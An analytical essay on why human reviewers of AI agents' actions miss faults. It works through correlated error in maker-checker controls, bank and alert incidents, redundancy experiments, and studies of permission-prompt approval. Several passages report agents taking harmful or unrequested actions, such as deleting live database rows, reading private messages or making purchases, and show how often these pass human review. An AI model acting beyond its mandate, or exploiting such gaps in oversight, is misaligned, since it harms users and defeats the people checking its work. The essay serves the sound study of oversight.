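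On 11 August Citibank meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Some of them were also exchanging their part of the loan, which the bank's software couldn't easily handle, so staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They planned to divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank.

To divert the principal, the maker had to set three fields on the screen to the wash account, as the bank's manual instructed. But the maker, the checker and the senior manager who gave final approval all believed that setting the field labelled "principal" was enough, so the maker set only that one.

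The checker reviewed the entry and told the manager by email that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager replied that it looked good and repeated that the principal was going to wash. As the checker completed the approval, the software displayed a prompt to confirm that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning fitted the plan and the checker continued. Citibank then sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money.

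Citibank's procedure had plenty of independence of interest, since theft would have required two employees of an outside contractor in India and a Citibank manager in the United States to collude. But it had almost no independence of error about where the principal was going. All three people considered the question and got it wrong for the same reason, which was that they believed one field was enough. Their emails may have made matters worse, because each message stated this belief as though somebody had confirmed it. Each person may also have relied on the others to be careful, but carefulness alone would not have helped someone who was sure the belief was correct.

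A better warning might have exposed the error. If the screen had shown that $894 million was about to leave, any of the three people could have seen that this was more than a hundred times the intended interest, even without knowing about the other two fields.

Citibank found the error the next morning when it reconciled its accounts. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money, such as the payments a bank intended to make and the sums that left its accounts, and investigating any difference. The comparison did not depend on what anyone believed about the wash account. The manager still held to that belief after the error was found, and at first reported to technical support that the software's wash account setting was broken.

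By then the lenders had the money. Some returned it, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, partly because the payments matched what Revlon owed them to the penny, so they had no reason to suspect a mistake. The appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

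### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that two employees missed the error and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit. The Financial Times, which first reported the story, said the third employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the entry within hours, and no money left the bank.

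This failure was probably different from the one in the Revlon payment, where the reviewers considered the right question but shared a wrong answer. Nobody who read and understood the figure of $81 trillion could have thought it correct, so the second employee presumably did not take it in, though public reports do not explain why. In both cases, a second person approved the error and a comparison of accounts later caught it.

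Citi told Lake that its "detective controls" had promptly found the error between two of its ledger accounts, and that preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That may well be true of $81 trillion, more than 500 times the bank's market value, but it is less reassuring for smaller sums. An internal report counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money, so each of these errors had presumably passed whatever approval came before processing. The count can't show how often Citi's checkers miss errors, because it leaves out the errors they caught.

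### One officer in Hawaii

Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 is a case where a second person would probably have helped. During a drill at 8:07 on a Saturday morning, an officer at the state's emergency management agency sent phones and broadcasters a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator.

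A supervisor had begun the drill by playing a recorded message over the phone to three officers. The message opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but wrongly included "this is not a drill" in between. The officer at the alert terminal later said they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the threat was real. The others in the room understood that it was an exercise, but the agency let one officer send a missile alert without a colleague's agreement. The first sign of trouble came a minute after the officer sent the alert, when it sounded on the officer's own phone. The agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction through the same alerting systems.

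In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, McGinnis (2018) concluded that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since only the sender held the mistaken belief. At Citibank, by contrast, the second and third people shared the first person's error.

McGinnis's conclusion still depends on what the second officer would have seen. The drill was supposed to end with a test message, and the software showed the same prompt for tests and live alerts, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", without showing the text again. An officer who knew about the drill and saw only that prompt might have confirmed the live alert, thinking it was the test. Wiley also noted that the sender had refused an interview, so investigators could not rule out that the sender knew it was a drill and chose the live template by accident. In that case, a second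 officer would have helped only by looking at the template.

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* blamed the false missile alert on a combination of human error and inadequate safeguards. The agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and test, and it asked its software supplier to separate alerts from tests more clearly. A second officer's validation would have helped much less if the recording had left out the word "exercise", because all the officers heard the recording over the same speakerphone.

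### Two people to confirm a face

European law already applies a two-person rule to the output of some AI systems. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. In the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could do serious harm.

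The requirement is not yet in force; the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the date it begins to apply. Systems already in use by then come under the requirement only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The word "separately" suggests that one person should not just countersign the other's decision. But two people who check separately can still make the same mistake. When a system searches a large database for the most similar face and gets the wrong person, that person tends to look very like the one on camera. Two trained people who compare the same pair of pictures may both be fooled by the resemblance. They would be more likely to catch the error if one of them checked something else, such as whether the person in the database was in the country that day.

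### What carries over to agents

The most direct lesson is that neither party should be able to complete the act alone. Hawaii's alert system had a confirmation prompt but lacked this protection, because the person who chose the alert also answered the prompt.

Review gates can also copy the sealed envelope, which is useful because the code inside comes from a source that the sender of the order cannot alter. For a supplier payment, the clerk can check the bank account number against one the company recorded before the invoice arrived, or call a phone number taken from the original contract. The clerk should not use the phone number in the letter announcing the change of account, since a forger would have supplied that too. The agent must also be unable to alter the source.

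Reconciliation works well for agent actions because a program can do much of it. Each morning the company could compare the payments from its bank account with its purchase orders and delivery records. This would expose a second payment for the same machine parts, even if both the agent and the clerk had thought it was due. But if the agent paid $18,400 to a thief's account under the supplier's name, the company's ledger and the bank statement would show the same amount and date. The error might appear only when the company compared its records with the supplier's statement, which would still show the invoice as unpaid.

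Reconciliation also happens after a payment is released. That delay cost Citi little in 2024, when the wrong entry was still inside the bank, but a great deal in 2020, when the money had already left. Companies can hold large or unusual payments overnight so that reconciliation is more likely to catch an error while they can still cancel the payment.

### What does not carry over

Maker-checker procedures work partly by deterrence. An employee considering fraud knows that a colleague will check the payment and that discovery could mean dismissal or prison. An agent has no salary or liberty to lose, so although its developers can train it to avoid misconduct, review does not deter it as it would a human maker. An outsider who plants instructions in an invoice may not be deterred either, especially if they are in another country. When the maker is an agent, the review gate therefore depends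 more on the reviewer catching faulty payments.

A company also can't assume that the agent and the reviewer have the same knowledge. The Air Force wants both people to be able to detect a wrong step in the task, but a clerk may see a one-page summary of a payment for which the agent has read a contract and forty emails. The clerk may also know something the agent doesn't, such as a dispute that nobody has written down. That can make the clerk a valuable check, but only on payments where this knowledge matters. A company could limit the agent to tasks that its reviewers could do themselves, but it would give up some of the reasons for having an agent.

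Finally, a human maker works at roughly the same pace as a human checker. Suppose a maker needs four minutes to prepare a payment. The maker can prepare 2,400 payments in a month of 160 working hours, and a full-time checker can spend four minutes on each. The invented company's agent prepares 10,000 payments a month, which leaves its clerk 58 seconds for each one even if the clerk does nothing else. Doubling the agent's work without hiring anyone would halve that time. An agent can also keep adding payments to the queue all night, after a human maker would have stopped work.

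## What correlated error is and how much protection it removes

People usually justify a review gate by multiplying two small numbers, the agent's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate. The invented company's agent gets 1.9% of its payments wrong. Suppose the clerk, tested on faults planted evenly across all kinds of payment, misses 15% of them. The product is 0.285%, or 28.5 escapes among a month's 10,000 payments. Like the earlier estimate of 19 escapes, this figure holds only if the clerk catches the agent's faults as often as the planted ones.

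### Three premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The agent rarely prepares a faulty payment.
2. The clerk rarely misses a fault.
3. The agent and the clerk fail independently of each other.
4. Therefore, very few faulty payments escape.

The company can check the first premise by auditing the agent's payments and the second by planting faults for the clerk to find. Neither check tests the third premise, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

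Suppose a clerk would overlook a fault in 1,500 of the month's 10,000 payments and catch one in the other 8,500. This clerk would miss 15% of faults planted evenly across the payments. But the clerk would catch all 190 of the agent's faults if they fell among the 8,500, and miss all of them if they fell among the 1,500. The agent's error rate and the clerk's miss rate are the same in both cases, so those two figures alone allow any number of escapes from zero to 190. The Revlon payment was close to the case where every fault escapes, because the checker and the manager held the same mistaken belief as the maker.

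The agent's and the clerk's errors are independent if learning that the agent got a payment wrong would not change the chance that the clerk would miss a fault in it. Their errors can be correlated even if the two never communicate. For example, a badly scanned invoice from an unfamiliar supplier may mislead both. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence is a property of a pair. The same reviewer's errors may therefore be independent of one agent's and strongly correlated with another's.

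### The covariance formula

The mathematics used here comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote on each answer. If the versions failed independently, two of them would almost never be wrong at once.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was probably false. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on x. If a company picks two of these programmers at random and keeps them apart, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

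chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Two programs written by people who have never met will therefore fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, because some inputs are harder than others.

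In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods, so that an input could be hard for one and easy for the other. A review gate needs this version, because the agent and the clerk do different jobs. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent prepares payment x wrongly, and t(x) the chance that the clerk misses the fault if it does. The chance of an escape on that payment is b(x)·t(x), and the overall escape rate is the average of this product, written E[b·t]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

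E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The product argument leaves out the second term, the covariance. The covariance is positive if the payments that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the clerk, and negative if the clerk tends to do best where the agent does worst. It is zero if the agent or the clerk is equally reliable on every payment.

The formula uses the value of t(x) at the real gate. If the clerk reads the agent's explanation and finds it persuasive, t(x) may be higher than in a test without the explanation.

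### The payments example

Suppose that the agent and the clerk both find unusual payments harder:

| | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's fault rate | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Faulty payments | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Clerk's miss rate | 10% | 60% | 36.3% |
| Escapes | 9 | 60 | 69 |

These rates are invented, but they agree with the figures above, and the agent's faults still total 190. If faults were planted evenly across all payments, nine in ten would fall on routine ones, so the clerk would miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of them. The product argument therefore predicts 28.5 escapes, but the true number is 69. The covariance of 0.00405 accounts for the other 40.5.

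The clerk misses 36.3% of the agent's faults rather than 15% because the faults are concentrated in unusual payments, which the clerk is bad at checking. Only 10% of all payments are unusual, but 53% of the faulty ones are. The agent and the clerk therefore tend to make errors on the same payments, even though neither has influenced the other.

The company would not see this in its averages. It could test the agent and the clerk separately, measure both error rates accurately, and still underestimate by more than half how many errors get past review.

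### The coincident-failure ratio

Dividing the observed escapes by the number expected under independence gives the coincident-failure ratio:

69 ÷ 28.5 = 2.4

A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio above 1 means that the two parties fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Ghanem gives an equivalent definition that is easier to use. It divides the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own faults by the reviewer's miss rate on faults that someone planted independently of the agent. For the clerk, this is 36.3% ÷ 15%, or 2.4 again.

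The result depends on which faults the company plants, even if the clerk and the agent stay the same. If a trainer tests the clerk only on routine payments, the miss rate is 10%. The optimistic estimate of 19 escapes a month uses that rate, and the ratio measured against it would be 3.6.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because no more faults can escape than the agent makes. Even if every one of the agent's faults gets through, the ratio can't exceed 6.7 for a clerk who misses 15% of planted faults, or 2 for one who misses half. A low ratio may therefore mean that the reviewer is independent of the agent, or just that the reviewer misses many faults of any kind. Readers also need the number of escapes to interpret it.

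### When the agent gets better

Suppose the vendor improves the agent so that its fault rate on routine payments drops from 1% to 0.1%, while its fault rate on unusual payments stays the same. The agent now makes 109 faults a month instead of 190, a fall of 43%. But escapes fall only from 69 to 61, because the clerk was already catching nine in ten of the 81 faults that the update removed.

The clerk's miss rate on the agent's faults rises from 36% to 56%, though the clerk works as before. Most of the faults that the clerk was good at catching are gone, and those that remain are mainly the kind that people miss. A manager who saw the number of faults the clerk stopped each month fall from 121 to 48 might wrongly conclude that the clerk had become careless, or that the agent hardly needed checking any more.

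If the vendor had instead cut the fault rate on unusual payments from 10% to 1%, the agent would make 100 faults a month, about as many as in the first case, but only 15 would escape. The agent would then have the same fault rate on every payment, so the covariance would be zero and the product argument would give the right answer.

A gate's monetary value is the loss it prevents minus what it costs to run. Suppose an escape costs the company $200 on average, and the clerk works 160 hours a month at $40 an hour, or $6,400. The clerk also wrongly holds up about 1% of sound payments, at $10 each in late fees and phone calls, which adds roughly $1,000. The gate therefore costs about $7,400 a month, no matter how good the agent is.

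| | Original agent | Fewer routine faults | Fewer unusual faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults prepared | 190 | 109 | 100 |
| Escapes predicted by independence | 28.5 | 16 | 15 |
| Actual escapes | 69 | 61 | 15 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Faults stopped | 121 | 48 | 85 |
| Net monthly value of the gate | $16,800 | $2,200 | $9,600 |

After the improvement on routine payments, the gate is worth about an eighth of what it was. A manager who assumed that the agent's and reviewer's errors were independent would have expected it to be worth about $11,100. The gate now pays for itself only if the average escape costs more than about $154, up from $61.

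Almost all of the gate's remaining value comes from checking the unusual payments. Checking the 9,000 routine ones now stops about eight faults, worth $1,620, but costs around $6,700, nine-tenths of the cost of the gate. On these figures, the company would do better to have the clerk check only the unusual payments, perhaps using the time saved to check them more thoroughly.

The company has reasons to hesitate before doing that. An average of $200 may include a rare fraud that looks routine but costs $200,000. The company also needs a reliable way to tell which payments are unusual. If it stops looking at routine payments altogether, it may not notice when the agent starts getting them wrong again.

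### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

The formula shows that correlated error is possible, and experiments with software have shown that it is common. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each had to pass 200 random tests, and those that passed then ran on the same million test cases.

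Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. Given how often each program failed, about 126 joint failures would be expected if the failures were independent, so the actual number was roughly ten times higher.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle can be either zero or 180 degrees. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed.

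In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the faults did not come simply from having the same teachers. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves the shared ones. A compiler or a test often exposes a slip that only one person makes, while a common misconception survives because the testers hold it too. If so, ordinary quality control tends to make a system more reliable while making its remaining errors more like everyone else's, as with the improved payments agent.

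Supporters of multi-version software criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They had tested one fairly small problem and concluded only that using several versions together might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

### The same experiment with coding agents

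Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

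The agents most often went wrong on the part of the specification about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side will contain them. These programs therefore sometimes reported that the points did not fit when they did.

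Using a different supplier gave little protection. Among pairs of programs from different coding agents where both had failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different programming languages made little difference either. A buyer of two products from different companies, written in different languages, would have had good reason to expect their failures to overlap less.

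Combining programs still helped by removing errors that only one program made. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two better programs could outvote. The worst groups failed 419 times, and voting could not prevent those failures because at least two of the three members shared the mistake.

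*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models, all released in 2025 or earlier, wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did. Errors overlapped most on the hardest cases, as they did with the unusual payments.

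Voting among groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24%. Mixing models therefore recovered some of the lost protection, but changing the wording of the request made almost no difference.

None of these experiments tested a person reviewing an agent's work. Knight and Leveson compared people with people, and the two newer studies compared models with models. Both the students and the agents made mistakes on points of geometry, which suggests that some problems are hard for almost anybody. But the overlap between an agent's errors and a reviewer's could be smaller than the overlap between two programs, because the reviewer has not learned from the same text as the agent. It could also be larger, because a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first is less independent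 than a student working alone.

### How nuclear engineers estimate dependence

Nuclear safety analysts have had to quantify this problem for decades, because many power plant procedures rely on one operator to check another. Their standard tool is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the method in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst first estimates k, the chance that the second person would fail if the first person's failure had no effect on them. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, and an equation raises k accordingly.

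All five equations have the same form:

chance that the second fails, given that the first failed = a + (1 − a)·k

Here a is the degree of dependence, from zero to 1. One way to picture it is that in a share a of cases the second person is certain to repeat the failure, and in the rest the second person works independently. Applied to a clerk whose independent miss rate is 15%, the five levels give:

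| Level of dependence | a | Clerk's miss rate | Escapes from 190 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 15% | 28.5 |
| Low | 1/20 | 19% | 37 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 27% | 52 |
| High | 1/2 | 58% | 109 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 190 |

The clerk in the payments example misses 36.3% of the agent's faults, so *a* is about 25%, between moderate and high.

The equation implies that the miss rate cannot fall below 5% even when dependence is low. If the company trained the clerk until k was one in a thousand, the clerk would still miss 5.1% of the agent's faults. Once a reviewer is reasonably good, reducing dependence lowers the miss rate more than further training does.

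Swain and Guttmann illustrated the levels of dependence with a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures again in the same direction, dependence is high. If he adds it from bottom to top, dependence is low, though he may still misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day, his arithmetic is practically independent, but he will probably misinterpret an ambiguous instruction the same way again. If he takes a false but believable list of expenses to an accountant, the accountant depends on it completely. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice is in much the same position as the accountant.

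They considered zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They thought complete dependence was also unusual and expected most cases to fall in between.

The method's weak point is that the values of a did not come from data. Swain and Guttmann first set the levels at a quarter, a half and three-quarters, but rejected this spacing because the step from zero to low dependence made joint failures seem far too likely. They chose the present values because these gave believable results, and called them interim, but analysts still use them. *Improving the Foundational Knowledge of Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes the field's numbers for dependence as unsupported by literature or data.

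Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to estimate *a* from experiments. They examined pairs of procedure steps in records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. In one pair, five of 15 students failed the earlier step, and one of those five also failed the later one. That is a conditional failure rate of 20%, nearly all of which counts as dependence because they assumed *k* was 0.1%. Their eight published estimates of *a* range from about 20% to 100%.

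These estimates are too rough to replace the old values, and Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures. All eight examples include at least one, so they can't show how often dependence is low. The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed value of k. For one pair, Yang and Park estimate a at 53%, but students failed the later step a third of the time overall. If k were that high, the estimate would fall to 30%. The steps were also successive actions by the same student, so the results are weak evidence about one person checking another.

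Analysts also disagree about whether to assume dependence by default. THERP treats some dependence between small steps as normal. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, discuss a simpler method that borrows THERP's five levels but applies them to larger events, such as failing to diagnose a leak. They argue that events of this size are usually independent, and that analysts should assume dependence only if the same misunderstanding of the situation links the two failures. Such a misunderstanding makes a second error more likely until new information corrects it, but a slip by someone who understood the situation does not.

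Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, report that EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, released a new method for handling dependence in 2025. But Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that one coefficient could represent something that varies from input to input, and their objection applies to any method that gives a pair of tasks a single degree of dependence. For the payments clerk, an average value of 25% describes neither the routine payments, where the clerk does well, nor the unusual ones, where the clerk misses most faults. The average would also be out of date as soon as the agent improved.

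### Doing better than independence

Since the covariance can be negative, a pair can also let through fewer faults than independence predicts. Suppose that the company replaces its clerk with one who glances at routine payments but phones the supplier about every unusual one. The new clerk misses 20% of routine faults and only 5% of unusual ones. On faults planted evenly across all payments, this clerk misses 18.5% and looks worse than the old one, who missed 15%. But on the original agent's 190 faults, the results are:

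| | Old clerk | New clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine faults missed, of 90 | 9 | 18 |
| Unusual faults missed, of 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Escapes | 69 | 23 |
| Escapes predicted by independence | 28.5 | 35 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 2.4 | 0.65 |

The reviewer with the worse average lets through a third as many faults as the other, because this reviewer is better at catching the kinds of faults the agent tends to make. A company that used a general test to choose between the two reviewers would pick the wrong one.

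Littlewood and Miller's analysis showed that this is possible when two parties use different methods, and that developers could aim for it. The methods must differ in what makes a case hard. A phone call to a known number works as well for a new supplier as for an old one, so a strange invoice or changed bank account that confuses the agent does not make the call less reliable. A checker that differs only in name achieves much less. Ron and colleagues conclude that their different agents, models and languages did not amount to different methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

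Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers do not rely on chance to make two components fail differently. The designers work out how both could fail at once and then change the design to prevent it. For a review gate, this means finding out which errors the agent makes and giving the reviewer a check that catches them.

Ghanem notes that software with fixed rules can also provide this kind of difference, but only for the faults it covers. A program that compares invoice numbers will find a duplicate however confusing the invoice looks, but it will not detect that the buyer wanted to withhold payment until replacement goods arrived.

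However, a reviewer chosen to match one agent may be a poor match after that agent is updated. Suppose an update makes the agent better at unusual payments but worse at routine ones, so that it gets 1% of unusual payments and 2% of routine ones wrong. It still makes 190 faults a month. The clerk who phones about unusual payments would now let through about 37 of these faults, while the old clerk would have let through 24. The company could not tell from the agent's overall fault rate that the clerk who phones was now the worse reviewer.

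## How often human reviewers catch a faulty action

The clerk in the original payments example misses 36% of the agent's faults but only 15% of faults planted evenly across all payments, so the clerk's errors correlate with the agent's. A weak reviewer misses faults of every kind, perhaps because they are tired or rushed, or their screen shows too little.

Suppose a weak clerk took over and missed 36% of faults, regardless of where they occurred. About 69 faults a month would still get through, but the coincident-failure ratio would be 1 instead of 2.4. More time for each payment might help the weak clerk, while the correlated clerk needs better information about unusual payments.

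Researchers who study human review usually plant faults of their own choosing, so their results mainly measure how often reviewers miss those faults. The same reviewers might miss more or fewer of an agent's real faults.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest experiment of this kind on coding agents. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

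The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The company also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked only six that the check allowed. Those counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
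| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the automated check caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. A company that adds a human reviewer behind such a check would want the reviewer to do better on the commands the check misses. If the testers had done as well on the 116 missed commands as they did overall, they would have caught about 16 of them instead of six. If every command were different, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. But if the study reused a small set of commands, one or two that looked harmless to everyone could explain the gap.

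If the testers and the check missed commands independently, we would expect about 100 commands to be missed by both. The actual number was 110, or 1.1 times as many. Because the testers missed 86% of all the commands, even the strongest correlation could have raised this ratio only to 1.16, so a ratio close to 1 is little evidence that the misses were independent.

The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline explains only a small share of the misses. If all the testers had performed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still missed more than 870. The decline may also partly reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them.

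The 13.6% figure may not hold for working developers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison needs the rate at which each reviewer blocks safe commands as well.

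The 89% figure depends heavily on the commands being checked. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a rival approval system, tested Claude Code's built-in check on two collections of dangerous tasks. In one, 14.8% of tasks still ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval step. In the other, 62.7% ended in harm. The paper attributes such failures to a lack of visibility, since a command's text may not reveal what it will do. A person reading the same text can miss the harm for the same reason.

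### Approvals and harm in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate doesn't show how many bad commands got through. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows they are willing to refuse a proposal when they can understand it and have an opinion about it. But someone may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch faulty plans.

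Anthropic also compared the harm done in sessions with manual approval and sessions with the automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the comparison includes only flagged sessions, it also doesn't measure how common such harm is overall.

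Public accounts of accidents suggest that many users never look at the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These counts can't give a miss rate, since people seldom report an accident that a reviewer prevented. They do suggest that a more attentive reviewer would not have helped in every case.

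### What developers say about their own reviewing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse.

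Developers who carefully read the code their agents write do not seem to review the agents' actions more closely than other developers do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully read most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among the rest. Reading the finished code can't reveal everything the agent did, because a command that deletes a folder or sends a password elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

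Warning people about the danger may not be enough either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by heavy users hearing of more incidents and facing more prompts. A survey like this can't separate cause from effect, so it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

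### Two experiments with better results

Reviewers did better than Anthropic's testers in two smaller experiments, though they still missed a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked, and they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%.

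Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Skill also mattered, with success rates of 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers. How often participants used agents made no detectable difference.

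The type of defect mattered at least as much. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in one task but 8% in another. A single catch rate doesn't show this variation, and a company that tested its reviewers with only the easier defect would badly overestimate how often they catch defects.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions, blocking about 60%, and allowed 94% of the required ones.

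| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted faults | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | 60% |

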